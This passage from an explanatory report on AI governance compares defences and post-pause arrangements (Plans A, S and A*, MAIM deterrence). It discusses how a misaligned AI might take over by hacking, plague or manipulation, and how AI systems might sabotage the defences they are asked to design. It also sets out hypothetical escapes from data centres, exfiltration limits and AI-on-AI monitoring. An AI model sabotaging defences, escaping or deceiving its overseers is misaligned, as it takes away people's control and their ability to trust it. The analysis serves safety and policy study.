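| 50% | 1.9 times | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 3.4 times | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 6.7 times | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Measures that covered three-quarters of transmission would stop the Covid-like disease. But a designer of biological weapons would aim for something closer to measles, and stopping that would require covering almost everyone.

The equipment is affordable. A portable filter for one room costs around $200, so one for every two Americans would cost about $34 billion, plus replacement filters and electricity. That is less than a third of what a 90 per cent cut would cost chip owners each year. But factories would have to make 170 million filters, so a two-year programme would probably have to start with hospitals, schools and public transport. Buterin said in 2024 that many useful measures against disease would require no compulsion and at most $5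 billion of government money.

Early-warning systems could also expand within two years. Many countries began testing sewage for Covid during the pandemic. Ordinary tests look for known genetic sequences, so they can miss a new virus. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar virus, even before it makes anyone ill. Such sequencing is the best defence against the slow, silent infection in *AI 2027*, provided that laboratories sample enough places and somebody acts on the results.

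Vaccines are harder to speed up. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorised a vaccine in December. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced its trial results. Governments could remove delays like that in advance and pay for factories to stand ready. Buterin imagines a well-defended world in which local laboratories receive instructions for making a vaccine within weeks, but he sets it in 2042.

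These defences don't cover every biological threat. Buterin excludes mirror life, which is built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules and which immune systems might not recognise. Air filters would also do little against a germ that spread through soil or food.

### Resisting manipulation

One of Buterin's favourite tools against manipulation is Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so it is hard for one political side to control the notes.

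Community notes reduce the sharing of misleading posts, but they often arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that people reposted a post about 46 per cent less after a note appeared. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing had already happened. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the feature, and suspected that notes were too slow. Both studies used statistical comparisons of posts, not randomised trials.

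A randomised experiment gives better evidence that AI itself can help. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI model talked with about 2,200 Americans and argued against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result also supports Buterin's fear, since an AI that can talk people out of a false belief might also be able to persuade them of one.

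Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest and warns them when somebody is trying to manipulate them. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for false rumours and suspicious links. He thinks a personal AI could resist a superintelligent persuader if it was only slightly less intelligent than the persuader, but no experiment has tested anything like that.

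Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such defences will arrive in time. In a comment on Buterin's reply, he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions caused by AI, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Kokotajlo objects that if the leading companies fail to make their own AI trustworthy, nobody else will have a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable and could protect the public.

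A two-year programme could at least protect the people who make the most important decisions. Buterin suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key staff at AI companies, many of whom already consult several AI models. Governments could also require officials to confirm dangerous orders in person, which would work even if an AI could imitate anyone's voice.

### Routes nobody has defended

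Abram Demski, another commenter on Buterin's reply, argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any people can think of now. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect destructive technologies that nobody has specifically anticipated. Defences against hacking, plague and manipulation might therefore be irrelevant.

Defences against the known routes also help less because an attacker can choose among them. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over by hacking, 40 per cent by plague and 30 per cent by manipulation. If defenders halve the first figure, the AI can switch to plague, so its chance of success falls only to 40 per cent. Halving all three would cut it to 25 per cent, because hacking would again be the AI's best option.

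Kokotajlo argues that even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the two largest economies. He also compares misaligned superintelligence to murder, which societies prevent mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour.

Another problem, which Demski raises, is that the best AI systems would be designing the defences. If those systems wanted to take over, they could design bad defences or neglect the projects that would stop them. Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and comparing their list with the AI's, so that a suspicious omission would stand out. Kokotajlo thinks people would find it too hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary difference of opinion.

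The case for building defences during a cut is strong. Present models make many mistakes, but people can still check much of their work, and filters installed and programs verified before a superintelligence exists don't depend on its goodwill.

Defences can also be useful without stopping every superintelligence, because they raise the level of ability that an AI needs to be dangerous. If they raised it by six months of AI progress at the ordinary pace, the world would have six more months after the cut ended, or three more years under a restriction that kept progress six times slower. But a sudden breakthrough could use up that margin at once. Buterin acknowledged in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that whoever made such a leap first might be able to take over.

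The case for stronger defences is much better when the threat is human misuse, and that threat alone makes them worth building. A criminal group or small terrorist cell using AI has limited money, skills and time, and can't switch easily from hacking to biology. If people can run today's most alarming models at home about a year after a cut begins, many more such groups will have access, and no agreement between governments will control them all.

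### Which defences would outlast a cut?

The defences differ greatly in how much attention they need once people have built them.

| Defence | What two years could achieve | What it needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known flaws | Most serious flaws that current AI can find, if checking speeds up | Constant searching, because new code brings new flaws |
| Formally verified software | Small, critical programs | New proofs when the software changes |
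| Clean indoor air | Hospitals, schools and transport | New filters and lamps, and electricity |
| Sewage sequencing | National networks in richer countries | Laboratories, staff and yearly funding |
| Fast vaccines | Faster approvals and some spare factories | Regular orders or subsidies |
| Community Notes and similar tools | Faster notes on more platforms | Volunteers and the platform owner's support |
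| Personal AI advisers | Tools for officials and other key people | New models that keep up with the best persuaders |

Verified software and clean air would be the most durable defences. A correct proof about a program stays correct however capable the attacker becomes, although the attacker may get around the program through faulty hardware or a person with a password. An air filter removes engineered and natural viruses alike, and replacing it requires no expertise.

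Personal advisers would lose their value fastest. The persuaders could improve within weeks of the chips coming back on, and an adviser trained during the cut would soon be out of date. Software repairs would hold up better, though a much stronger model could still find flaws that nobody had seen before. Releasing the chips in stages would help both, especially if defenders got the newest models several weeks before anyone else.

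The biological programmes are more likely to fail because governments stop paying. Buterin complained in 2024 that work on vaccines and indoor air had stalled once people tired of thinking about Covid. Successful defences make funding harder to sustain, because voters pay for them every year without seeing the epidemics they prevent. Governments would do better to write clean-air standards into building codes during the cut, while people are still frightened, than to rely on a budget that a later parliament can cancel.

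## Which lasting arrangements could replace the cut?

Clean air and verified software would help against many attackers, but probably not against a determined superintelligence. Governments may therefore also need a lasting limit on AI itself by the time a cut ends. The three main proposals differ in what they would limit. Under Plan A, governments would slow the search for better algorithms and let supervised computing power grow. Under Plan S, they would stop both AI research and large training runs. Under Plan A*, a less developed idea, they would keep chips scarce and let software research continue.

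### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story about the next 14 years. In the story, American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries act as they plausibly would. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
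| 2030 | The inspection system is ready, and companies start training again under joint rules |
| About 2035 | AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and governments hold it there |
| 2040 | Researchers are confident that they have solved alignment, and AI advances to superintelligence |

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. The scenario keeps AI at expert level for about five years, though summaries differ on this and Astral Codex Ten gives about ten.

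Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): governments should buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal collapses. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all of them could see what the others were doing. The United States and China would raise the limit on AI's abilities together, at the same rate.

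Public research is the most unusual part. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes research data centres whose code, experiments and results almost anyone could examine. Outsiders could buy computing time there and test the newest models. The models' files would stay secret so that a covert project or a terrorist couldn't copy them. To make theft harder, all information leaving a research centre would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second, and a public database would keep a copy.

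Astral Codex Ten's summary claims that stealing a model through such a channel would take decades. That depends on how much of the channel the thief could use. Stealing a model with ten trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, would take about 116 days at the channel's full speed, or 32 years with 1 per cent of the channel. The limit therefore works only if someone notices a customer buying far more of the channel than it needs.

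The designers have three reasons for making research public, the first being that regulators would get better advice. A METR researcher writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies are hard to assess now. METR had to explain in advance why it needed each piece of information, and for months only a few of its staff could see all the answers. The researcher's friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

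Publication would also reduce the reward for finding a better algorithm, since competitors could copy it at once. This effect is probably modest, because researchers like to publish and the freedom to do so might attract more of them to the work. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's designers, has accepted that most of the slowing must come from regulation. The third reason is that companies in many countries could catch up with the leaders, making it harder for one company or president to control all the most capable AI.

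The cost is that secret projects could read the published research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's designers, gives a rough estimate of how much they would gain. It assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, of which 67 per cent would leak, and half from larger training runs, whose benefits would leak only if someone stole the models. With a 10 per cent leak of models:

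share of progress that leaks = ½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0.10 ≈ 38 per cent

If researchers and auditors instead lived inside sealed data centres and told the outside world almost nothing, the estimate would fall to 7 per cent. But then nobody outside could check their judgement. The designers chose openness because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They would also try to get most progress from more chips, which are easier to guard than algorithms.

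The plan depends most on the years at expert level. Operators would keep the AI systems in guarded data centres, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did. Billions of copies of these systems would work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than ten years to solve it, but a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people might need only a few. If alignment was still unsolved after that, the governments could keep AI at expert level for longer.

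Meanwhile, in the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" from the profits from AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, he sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe. *Five counterintuitive insights* is more optimistic about a plan that governments carry out well, and compares it with two alternatives:

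| What governments do | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Carry out Plan A well for ten years | 95% |
| Cap compute harshly for ten years, with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| Nothing to slow AI | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, but the second row resembles a soft pause five times as long as Buterin's. By this estimate, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points and careful management adds another 45. An early or badly run slowdown could be worse than no slowdown.

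### Plan S

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed version of Plan S. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council and bring in as many other countries as possible.

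The halt has to cover the whole world because other developers are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Their most controversial rule is a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, including research on better algorithms. They dislike restricting research but give three reasons for it:

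- **Steady progress would defeat limits on chips.** They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After ten years it would have fallen about 59,000-fold, so two chips could do training that now takes 100,000.
- **A single discovery can save years.** By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, worth about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could defeat the treaty's limits with little warning.
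- **A different kind of AI might need far fewer chips.** Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss it.

Scher and colleagues think a research ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that every approved training run used known methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and if those failed, other governments could disrupt the forbidden work.

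Scher and colleagues favour such a long halt because they think alignment is probably very difficult and consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But leaders who had planned for a halt of decades could end it early, whereas a five-year treaty might be about to expire with alignment still unsolved and no plan for continuing. Governments would also need years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

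Scher and colleagues don't expect AI systems that do research to shorten the wait safely, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build. They believe leaders would agree to a halt if those leaders understood the danger, but admit that the political will doesn't exist today. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build trust and adding restrictions in stages.

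Eli Lifland, who helped write Plan A, prefers a shorter version of Plan S in which AI capabilities would stop improving for at least three to five years. Developers would then move towards expert-level AI, and eventually superintelligence, much more slowly than under Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario, which also describes the best versions of Plan S as a stop followed by a planned restart.

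This version needs a much less demanding agreement than MIRI's, because a treaty would not have to keep most of the restriction in place for a generation. But three to five years would probably not be enough if alignment requires a new science, and the restart would need the detailed safety rules that a halt postpones.

One reader of the scenario pointed out another weakness in its account of Plan S, which lets chip factories expand and chips improve during the halt. If the halt collapsed after decades, developers would have far more computing power than when it began, and AI could advance faster than if nobody had stopped. The MIRI draft also lets factories keep making chips, though it would track new ones. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with working data centres could break the treaty quickly. If the industry were dismantled, rebuilding it might take a decade or more, but they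 wanted to preserve safe uses of AI.

### Plan A*

The simplest successor to a compute cut would be to leave most of the chips off and stop making new ones. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, suggested something close to this, called Plan A*, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Plan A* would keep many of Plan A's other measures, but governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving. Its proponent thinks the chip restrictions alone could often delay AI by 15 to 30 years.

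Nobody has published a detailed plan, so the estimate needs checking. The LessWrong model's slowdown factor, N, gives a rough test:

delay = time remaining at the ordinary pace × (N − 1)

A lasting tenfold cut, with an N of 6, would delay dangerous AI by 15 to 30 years only if it were three to six years away when the cut began. If it were one year away, the delay would be five years. A hundredfold cut, with an N of 36, would delay it by about 35 years in that case, but nobody has evidence on how research would proceed for decades with so little computing.

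Merely stopping the growth of compute would do much less unless it happened soon. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, a freeze in 2027 has a much larger effect than one in 2029, after which superintelligence still arrives in about 2035. So the claim of 15 to 30 years is plausible for an early or very deep restriction, but not for one that begins, as Buterin proposed, when AI is already close to superintelligence.

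Another participant in the discussion would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make advanced ones, and the machines those factories use. This participant thinks rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, even if every country then tried to return to full speed. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

China's attempt to make the most advanced chip-printing machines suggests that rebuilding an advanced chip industry could take a decade. Another participant said China has been trying since about 2019. Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in 2025 and that the government wanted working chips by 2028. But a country rebuilding an industry that existed recently might move faster, because experienced engineers would still be alive and could have kept their notes.

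Destruction on that scale would also take away the newest processors for phones and ordinary computers. One of the scenario's writers also objects that scarcity makes a secret project more valuable. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage while everyone else is improving AI, but it might eventually produce the world's only superintelligence if everyone else has stopped. Supporters reply that the chips would wear out, possibly within about five years, and that spies would probably find the project.

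The most serious weakness of Plan A* is that it does not restrict software research. If someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, the shortage of chips would no longer protect anyone. Evidence that the best algorithms work mainly at large scale makes this less likely, but that evidence comes from one kind of AI. Some participants would therefore restrict publication as well. This would help keep discoveries from criminals and small companies, but it would do less to constrain the American and Chinese governments. Officials on both sides would have to see the research to supervise it, and either government could then use it secretly.

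Plan A* has one clear advantage over Plan A if the agreement collapses. Under Plan A, huge data centres would be ready for a race unless the two governments carried out their plan to destroy them. Under Plan A*, the racers would have better algorithms but would first have to build the factories and data centres.

### Should AI keep improving during the agreement?

Lifland's case for Plan A begins with the 35 to 40 per cent chance that a deal fails or is badly impaired within five years. Since a deal may not last, governments should use the time it provides to get as much useful work done as they safely can. If a deal collapsed after three years, Plan S would have given the world three years of research with the old AI. With Plan A, better AI would also have worked on alignment and helped officials make decisions, and researchers would have studied systems more like the ones they fear.

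He also guesses that Plan S is more likely to collapse, because better AI could help hold an agreement together. The scenario's example is a reliable lie detector that officials could use to prove they weren't cheating. One of its writers puts the chance of such a device at about two-thirds once AI reaches expert level. However, *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that AI would be little help in enforcing the deal at the start.

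Timing is also a problem for the rest of Lifland's argument. Expert-level AI arrives about five years into the deal, and on his estimate more than a third of deals would fail or weaken before then. A deal that collapsed in its fourth year would leave the world with more capable AI and more chips, but perhaps without the safety research meant to justify them. His argument is strongest if AI well below expert level can already do much of that research, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it can do some.

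A long halt would be harder to sustain. If the yearly risk of failure stayed at the level the plan's designers expect for years five to ten, only about 30 per cent of halt agreements would last 25 years. Supporters of MIRI's approach would probably have to negotiate the halt more than once.

Critics who replied to Lifland think he underestimates how much harder Plan A would be to run than a halt. A halt needs one main rule, that nobody trains more capable AI until there is very strong agreement that it is safe. Governments could enforce much of it with declarations and physical inspections. Under Plan A, regulators would repeatedly have to decide whether the next system was safe enough, while companies pressed them to approve it. Lifland accepts that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong.

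One participant in the LessWrong discussion uses an invented case to show how hard it is to regulate algorithms. An Indian company publishes a vague account of training data that makes its AI "smoother" to use. Some academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias and an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator acts, European and American companies have copied the method. The participant doubts that rules like these could slow progress in algorithms more than twofold, and trusts governments much more to control chips and factories.

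Small errors would also add up. Suppose 20 companies each release one major model a year for five years, and regulators have a 1 per cent chance of approving a catastrophic one each time. The chance of at least one such mistake is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent for each decision, it falls to about 10 per cent. The companies and error rates are illustrative, and the public scrutiny in Plan A should catch some mistakes. But nobody has shown that regulators can judge safety arguments for expert-level AI even that reliably.

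Another objection is that more capable AI brings the danger closer. One critic thinks current AI is good at the wrong things, so improving it would add risk without greatly speeding up the hardest alignment research. A ban on new frontier models is also a natural limit, because once governments have allowed several new generations, it is harder to explain why they should stop at the next one.

Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is less absolute. He expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and carry on regardless, but he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

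Critics of Lifland's Plan A also argue that long bans can work, and point to human cloning. Cloning is a weak precedent, because it offers a country far less money and military power than AI does. A much stronger argument of theirs is that Plan A needs regulators to have good judgement from the first year of training, whereas a halt gives governments time to find out whether their regulators have it.

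A two-year cut could help settle this. Inspectors could test regulators and companies' safety teams by giving them models that secretly had harmful aims. If the regulators often approved those models, governments would have good reason to extend the halt. If they rarely did, and AI was producing alignment research that held up when people checked it, Plan A would look more attractive. Governments don't have to choose between the plans before the cut begins, since Plan A also starts with a shutdown.

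### Making people more intelligent

Supporters of a long halt have to explain what would be different at the end of it. One answer is that people could become intelligent enough to solve alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. An advocate in the LessWrong discussion compares going ahead now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. The advocate argues that if everyone were much less intelligent, nobody would have noticed the danger from superintelligence. A more intelligent population might see solutions that nobody can now imagine.

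Participants discussed three main methods. Doctors could edit genes in adults' brains, engineers could connect brains to computers, or parents could use genetic technology to have more intelligent children.

The evidence that intelligence can be raised in adults is poor. One of the people behind a proposal to edit genes in adult brains now says that it was far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs in both editing genes and delivering the edits to brain cells. That person still wants a large project to attempt those breakthroughs. Many of the genes that affect intelligence may act mainly in childhood, while the brain is forming. Advocates are also doubtful about brain implants, at least in the near future.

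They are much more hopeful about children. One participant thinks genetic methods would very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations (30 IQ points) and could quite likely raise it by three to six. A gain of three would take an average person to an IQ of 145, a score about one person in 740 reaches, and a gain of six would take them to 190, which is beyond what tests can measure reliably. These figures are forecasts and do not come from trials. The participant's main doubt is whether the effects of many helpful genes would keep adding up.

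Even if the forecasts are right, the children would have to grow up before they could do research. An embryo created on the first day of a two-year cut would be a 15-month-old child when the cut ended. The person who now calls the adult proposal too optimistic thinks genetic methods for children are much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades. If the first children then needed 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, they would start work up to 45 years from now. That is too late for Plan A and probably for Plan A*, so only a halt as long as MIRI's would suit this approach.

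Changing a whole society would take longer still. One of the scenario's writers thinks a rise of three standard deviations across the population would take at least 40 years and would be very unlikely even within 60, because most people now find the idea strange or repugnant.

More intelligence might not make people more careful, either. The same writer points out that many very intelligent people already work at the companies racing to build superintelligence, and that enhanced people might build it faster. The advocate replies that most enhanced people would probably want to stop those companies, but neither side has evidence because no such people exist.

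Enhancement is therefore a reason to want a very long halt only for people who already think ordinary researchers can't solve alignment, even with AI's help. Governments could pay for early research on enhancement during a two-year cut, but the cut would end before that research could help.

### Preparing for each arrangement

During a cut, governments would first have to decide whether factories should keep making AI chips. Plan A needs more chips so that AI can improve without new algorithms and developers can use safer designs that take more computing power. Under Plan A*, however, every additional chip would weaken the restriction. If factories kept working while governments negotiated, companies would own far more idle chips and would demand permission to use them. Stopping production of AI chips during the cut would keep all three arrangements possible, since governments that chose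 Plan A could restart the factories later.

The times in the table assume that the United States and China have already agreed to act.

| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from a temporary cut | A full chip register, equipment to check training, and regulators who have practised judging safety | A full chip register, a legal definition of banned research, and a way to monitor the researchers | A full chip register and control of chip factories before idle chips return to use |
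| Time to set up | One to two years for the checking equipment | About four months for the register, and probably longer for the research ban | Months for the register, but nobody has published a full plan |
| What it leaves in place | Supervised training, public research and a rising limit on AI's abilities | Existing AI, specialised systems and a ban on more capable general AI | Software research and a small, controlled supply of chips |
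| How long it could delay superintelligence | About ten years | At least three to five years in Lifland's version, or decades in MIRI's | 15 to 30 years by its proponent's estimate, but much less if it starts late |
| How it is most likely to fail | Regulators approve a dangerous system, or the deal collapses with better AI and more chips in the world | Governments abandon it before researchers solve alignment, or a secret project continues alone | Someone finds an algorithm that needs few chips, or a country rebuilds its chip supply |

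## When would rising instability force a lasting restriction?

Events during a temporary cut in computing power could leave governments little choice between a lasting limit on AI and a return to full speed. Instability here means a growing risk of catastrophe, or of conflict between states, that a temporary cut no longer contains.

Governments agree to drastic measures more readily in a crisis, but by then it may be too late. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes about 100 war games run by the AI Futures Project. In many of them, though not most, the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres until they understood what was happening. They usually did so after a superintelligent AI had escaped. The games are weak evidence of what leaders would do, because players give up nothing real. Kokotajlo gives a better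 example: the Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation, then used export controls to stop the release of a Claude model.

### A serious incident near the end of the cut

Suppose that 20 months into a two-year cut, an AI system that had passed every safety test escapes from its data centre and disables a hospital network. That would be strong evidence that the safety work was unfinished, much stronger than an accident at a company that had skipped the tests.

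Suppose that regulators had been 70 per cent confident that the tests work, and that such an escape is four times as likely if they don't. After the escape, the odds that the tests work fall from 7:3 to 7:12, so the regulators' confidence should drop to about 37 per cent. A second, unrelated escape would lower it to about 13 per cent.

Regulators could also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a lack of incidents. With a tenth of the computing power, AI agents do roughly a tenth as much work and have fewer chances to misbehave. Two years without an incident would then provide about as much evidence of safety as 2.4 months without one at full computing power.

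A cut with a fixed end date fails here because governments would have only four months to negotiate an extension, while chip owners were preparing to restart. Governments would probably extend the cut without a new end date, or let owners use the chips to serve customers again but ban training more capable AI. The ban would cost users much less, but the chips would have to stay off if inspectors couldn't yet check compliance. For a 90 per cent cut, that would cost chip owners about $110 billion a year.

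A treaty could automatically extend the restriction by six months after a serious incident, but somebody would have to decide which incidents counted. A company close to restarting would have a reason to hide an escape, and a country that was behind would have a reason to exaggerate one.

### Dangerous AI on ordinary hardware

Buterin's cut could also fail if a model that runs on a home computer could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The cut exempts home computers, so it wouldn't stop people from using the model. Turning off more data centres wouldn't stop them either once the model's file had spread.

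Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the general problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial, moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless that civilisation changes how it governs itself. In Bostrom's main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never make one, but some would, and cities would not survive.

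Bostrom thinks three conditions expose the world to such a technology. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them too.

If n people could carry out an attack and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year, then:

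yearly chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If there are a million capable people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, the risk that at least one does is 63 per cent a year. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would reduce that risk to 1 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over a decade. To cut the ten-year risk to 1 per cent, they would have to stop 99.9 per cent.

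That is why Bostrom considers surveillance far beyond anything that exists. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers intervene if it detects something suspicious. He presents this as something survival might require after a black ball, and he discusses the danger of tyranny. The system would also be hard to run, because if the software wrongly flagged just one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,000 new false alarms to investigate.

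Buterin discusses the same scenario in *d/acc* and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid, writing that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. The second example is stronger because the origin of Covid is still unsettled. The objection is more persuasive for AI than for disease, because a government with such a surveillance system would probably also control some of the most powerful AI.

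But distrusting central power doesn't stop the one person in a million who is dangerous, and Buterin's answer to that threat is defence. Under the formula, a defence that defeats 99 per cent of attacks reduces the risk as much as police who catch 99 per cent of attackers, and nobody has to wear a tag. Defence can also be combined with ordinary policing. If each independently stops 90 per cent of attacks, only 1 per cent succeed. Every improvement in defence therefore reduces the surveillance a frightened government could justify.

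Governments would probably try milder restrictions before tags. They could ban companies from releasing the files of powerful models, register owners of the best graphics cards, or punish researchers who publish more efficient training methods. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Plan A considers penalties for spreading new knowledge the most effective way to slow AI research. All these measures would work much better before a dangerous model spread than afterwards. They would also greatly reduce scientific freedom, and they would be hard to repeal because nobody could confirm that the last copy of the model was gone.

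### When states threaten sabotage

A cut also depends on each government believing that the others have turned their chips off. A government could stop believing this if a rival expelled inspectors, moved chips to military bases or built data centres underground. Even an honest government could lose the others' trust. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, even China's government may not know where all the country's chips are, so it might be unable to prove its good faith.

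Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

The rivals would start with spying and secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and then bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because frontier AI needs large, fragile data centres and no great power would wait for a rival to gain total superiority.

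The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would strike back. Under MAIM, the threat is instead to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that MAIM can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors.

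They also expect threats of sabotage to lead to a lasting agreement. A state that wants to keep its data centres has a reason to let rivals see that nothing dangerous is happening inside. The restriction would involve permanent inspections, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking the rules. The drawback is that every large data centre would have to remain easy to attack.

Rivals may not know when to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. American officials from two administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. Spies could also mistake a harmless purchase of chips for a race to superintelligence.

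A simple rule shows how dangerous such mistakes could be. A government that thinks only about costs should strike when:

chance that the threat is real × loss from being dominated > loss from striking

Suppose a state counts permanent domination by a rival as a loss of 100, and a strike, including the risk of war, as a loss of 10. It should strike whenever it thinks a rival's project is more than 10 per cent likely to lead to such domination. If it always struck just above that level, about nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that were no threat. If it counted a strike as a loss of 50, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, but rivals would find its threat to strike less believable.

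Arnold adds that each side might attack early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war, but blame the race to superintelligence for that danger. They want governments to discuss their limits and start with small acts of sabotage as warnings. That is a fair defence of MAIM as an alternative to an uncontrolled race, but MAIM is much less attractive than a working agreement.

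Speed is another difficulty. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) notes that attacks on forbidden data centres depend on governments detecting progress while an attack would still prevent superintelligence. Abecassis thinks AI might get from autonomous research to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that stops its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would at least have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. But once it had protected them, only a larger attack would work.

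Rehman's two co-authors, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have each proposed ways to make an attack less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough that it need not win the race at all costs. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both ideas are safer than threats of preventive war. They would work well if a lead of a few months gave a country only a limited advantage, but they would not be enough if superintelligence could overcome every defence.

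### Plan A's version of mutual destruction

Plan A's designers want to make sabotage less likely to start a war. Under their proposal, the United States and China could each destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction and describes two ways to do it:

- American chips would stop unless they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States.
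- The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If a rival came to seize a data centre, the staff would presumably destroy the chips first.

Destroying the chips is meant to be very expensive for both sides, so that neither does it over a trade dispute. If a Chinese company tried a worrying new training method, the United States might threaten tariffs. It would destroy the chips only to stop something worse than the economic damage, such as an intelligence explosion.

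Plan A needs this protection because the plan lets computing power grow while holding back software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

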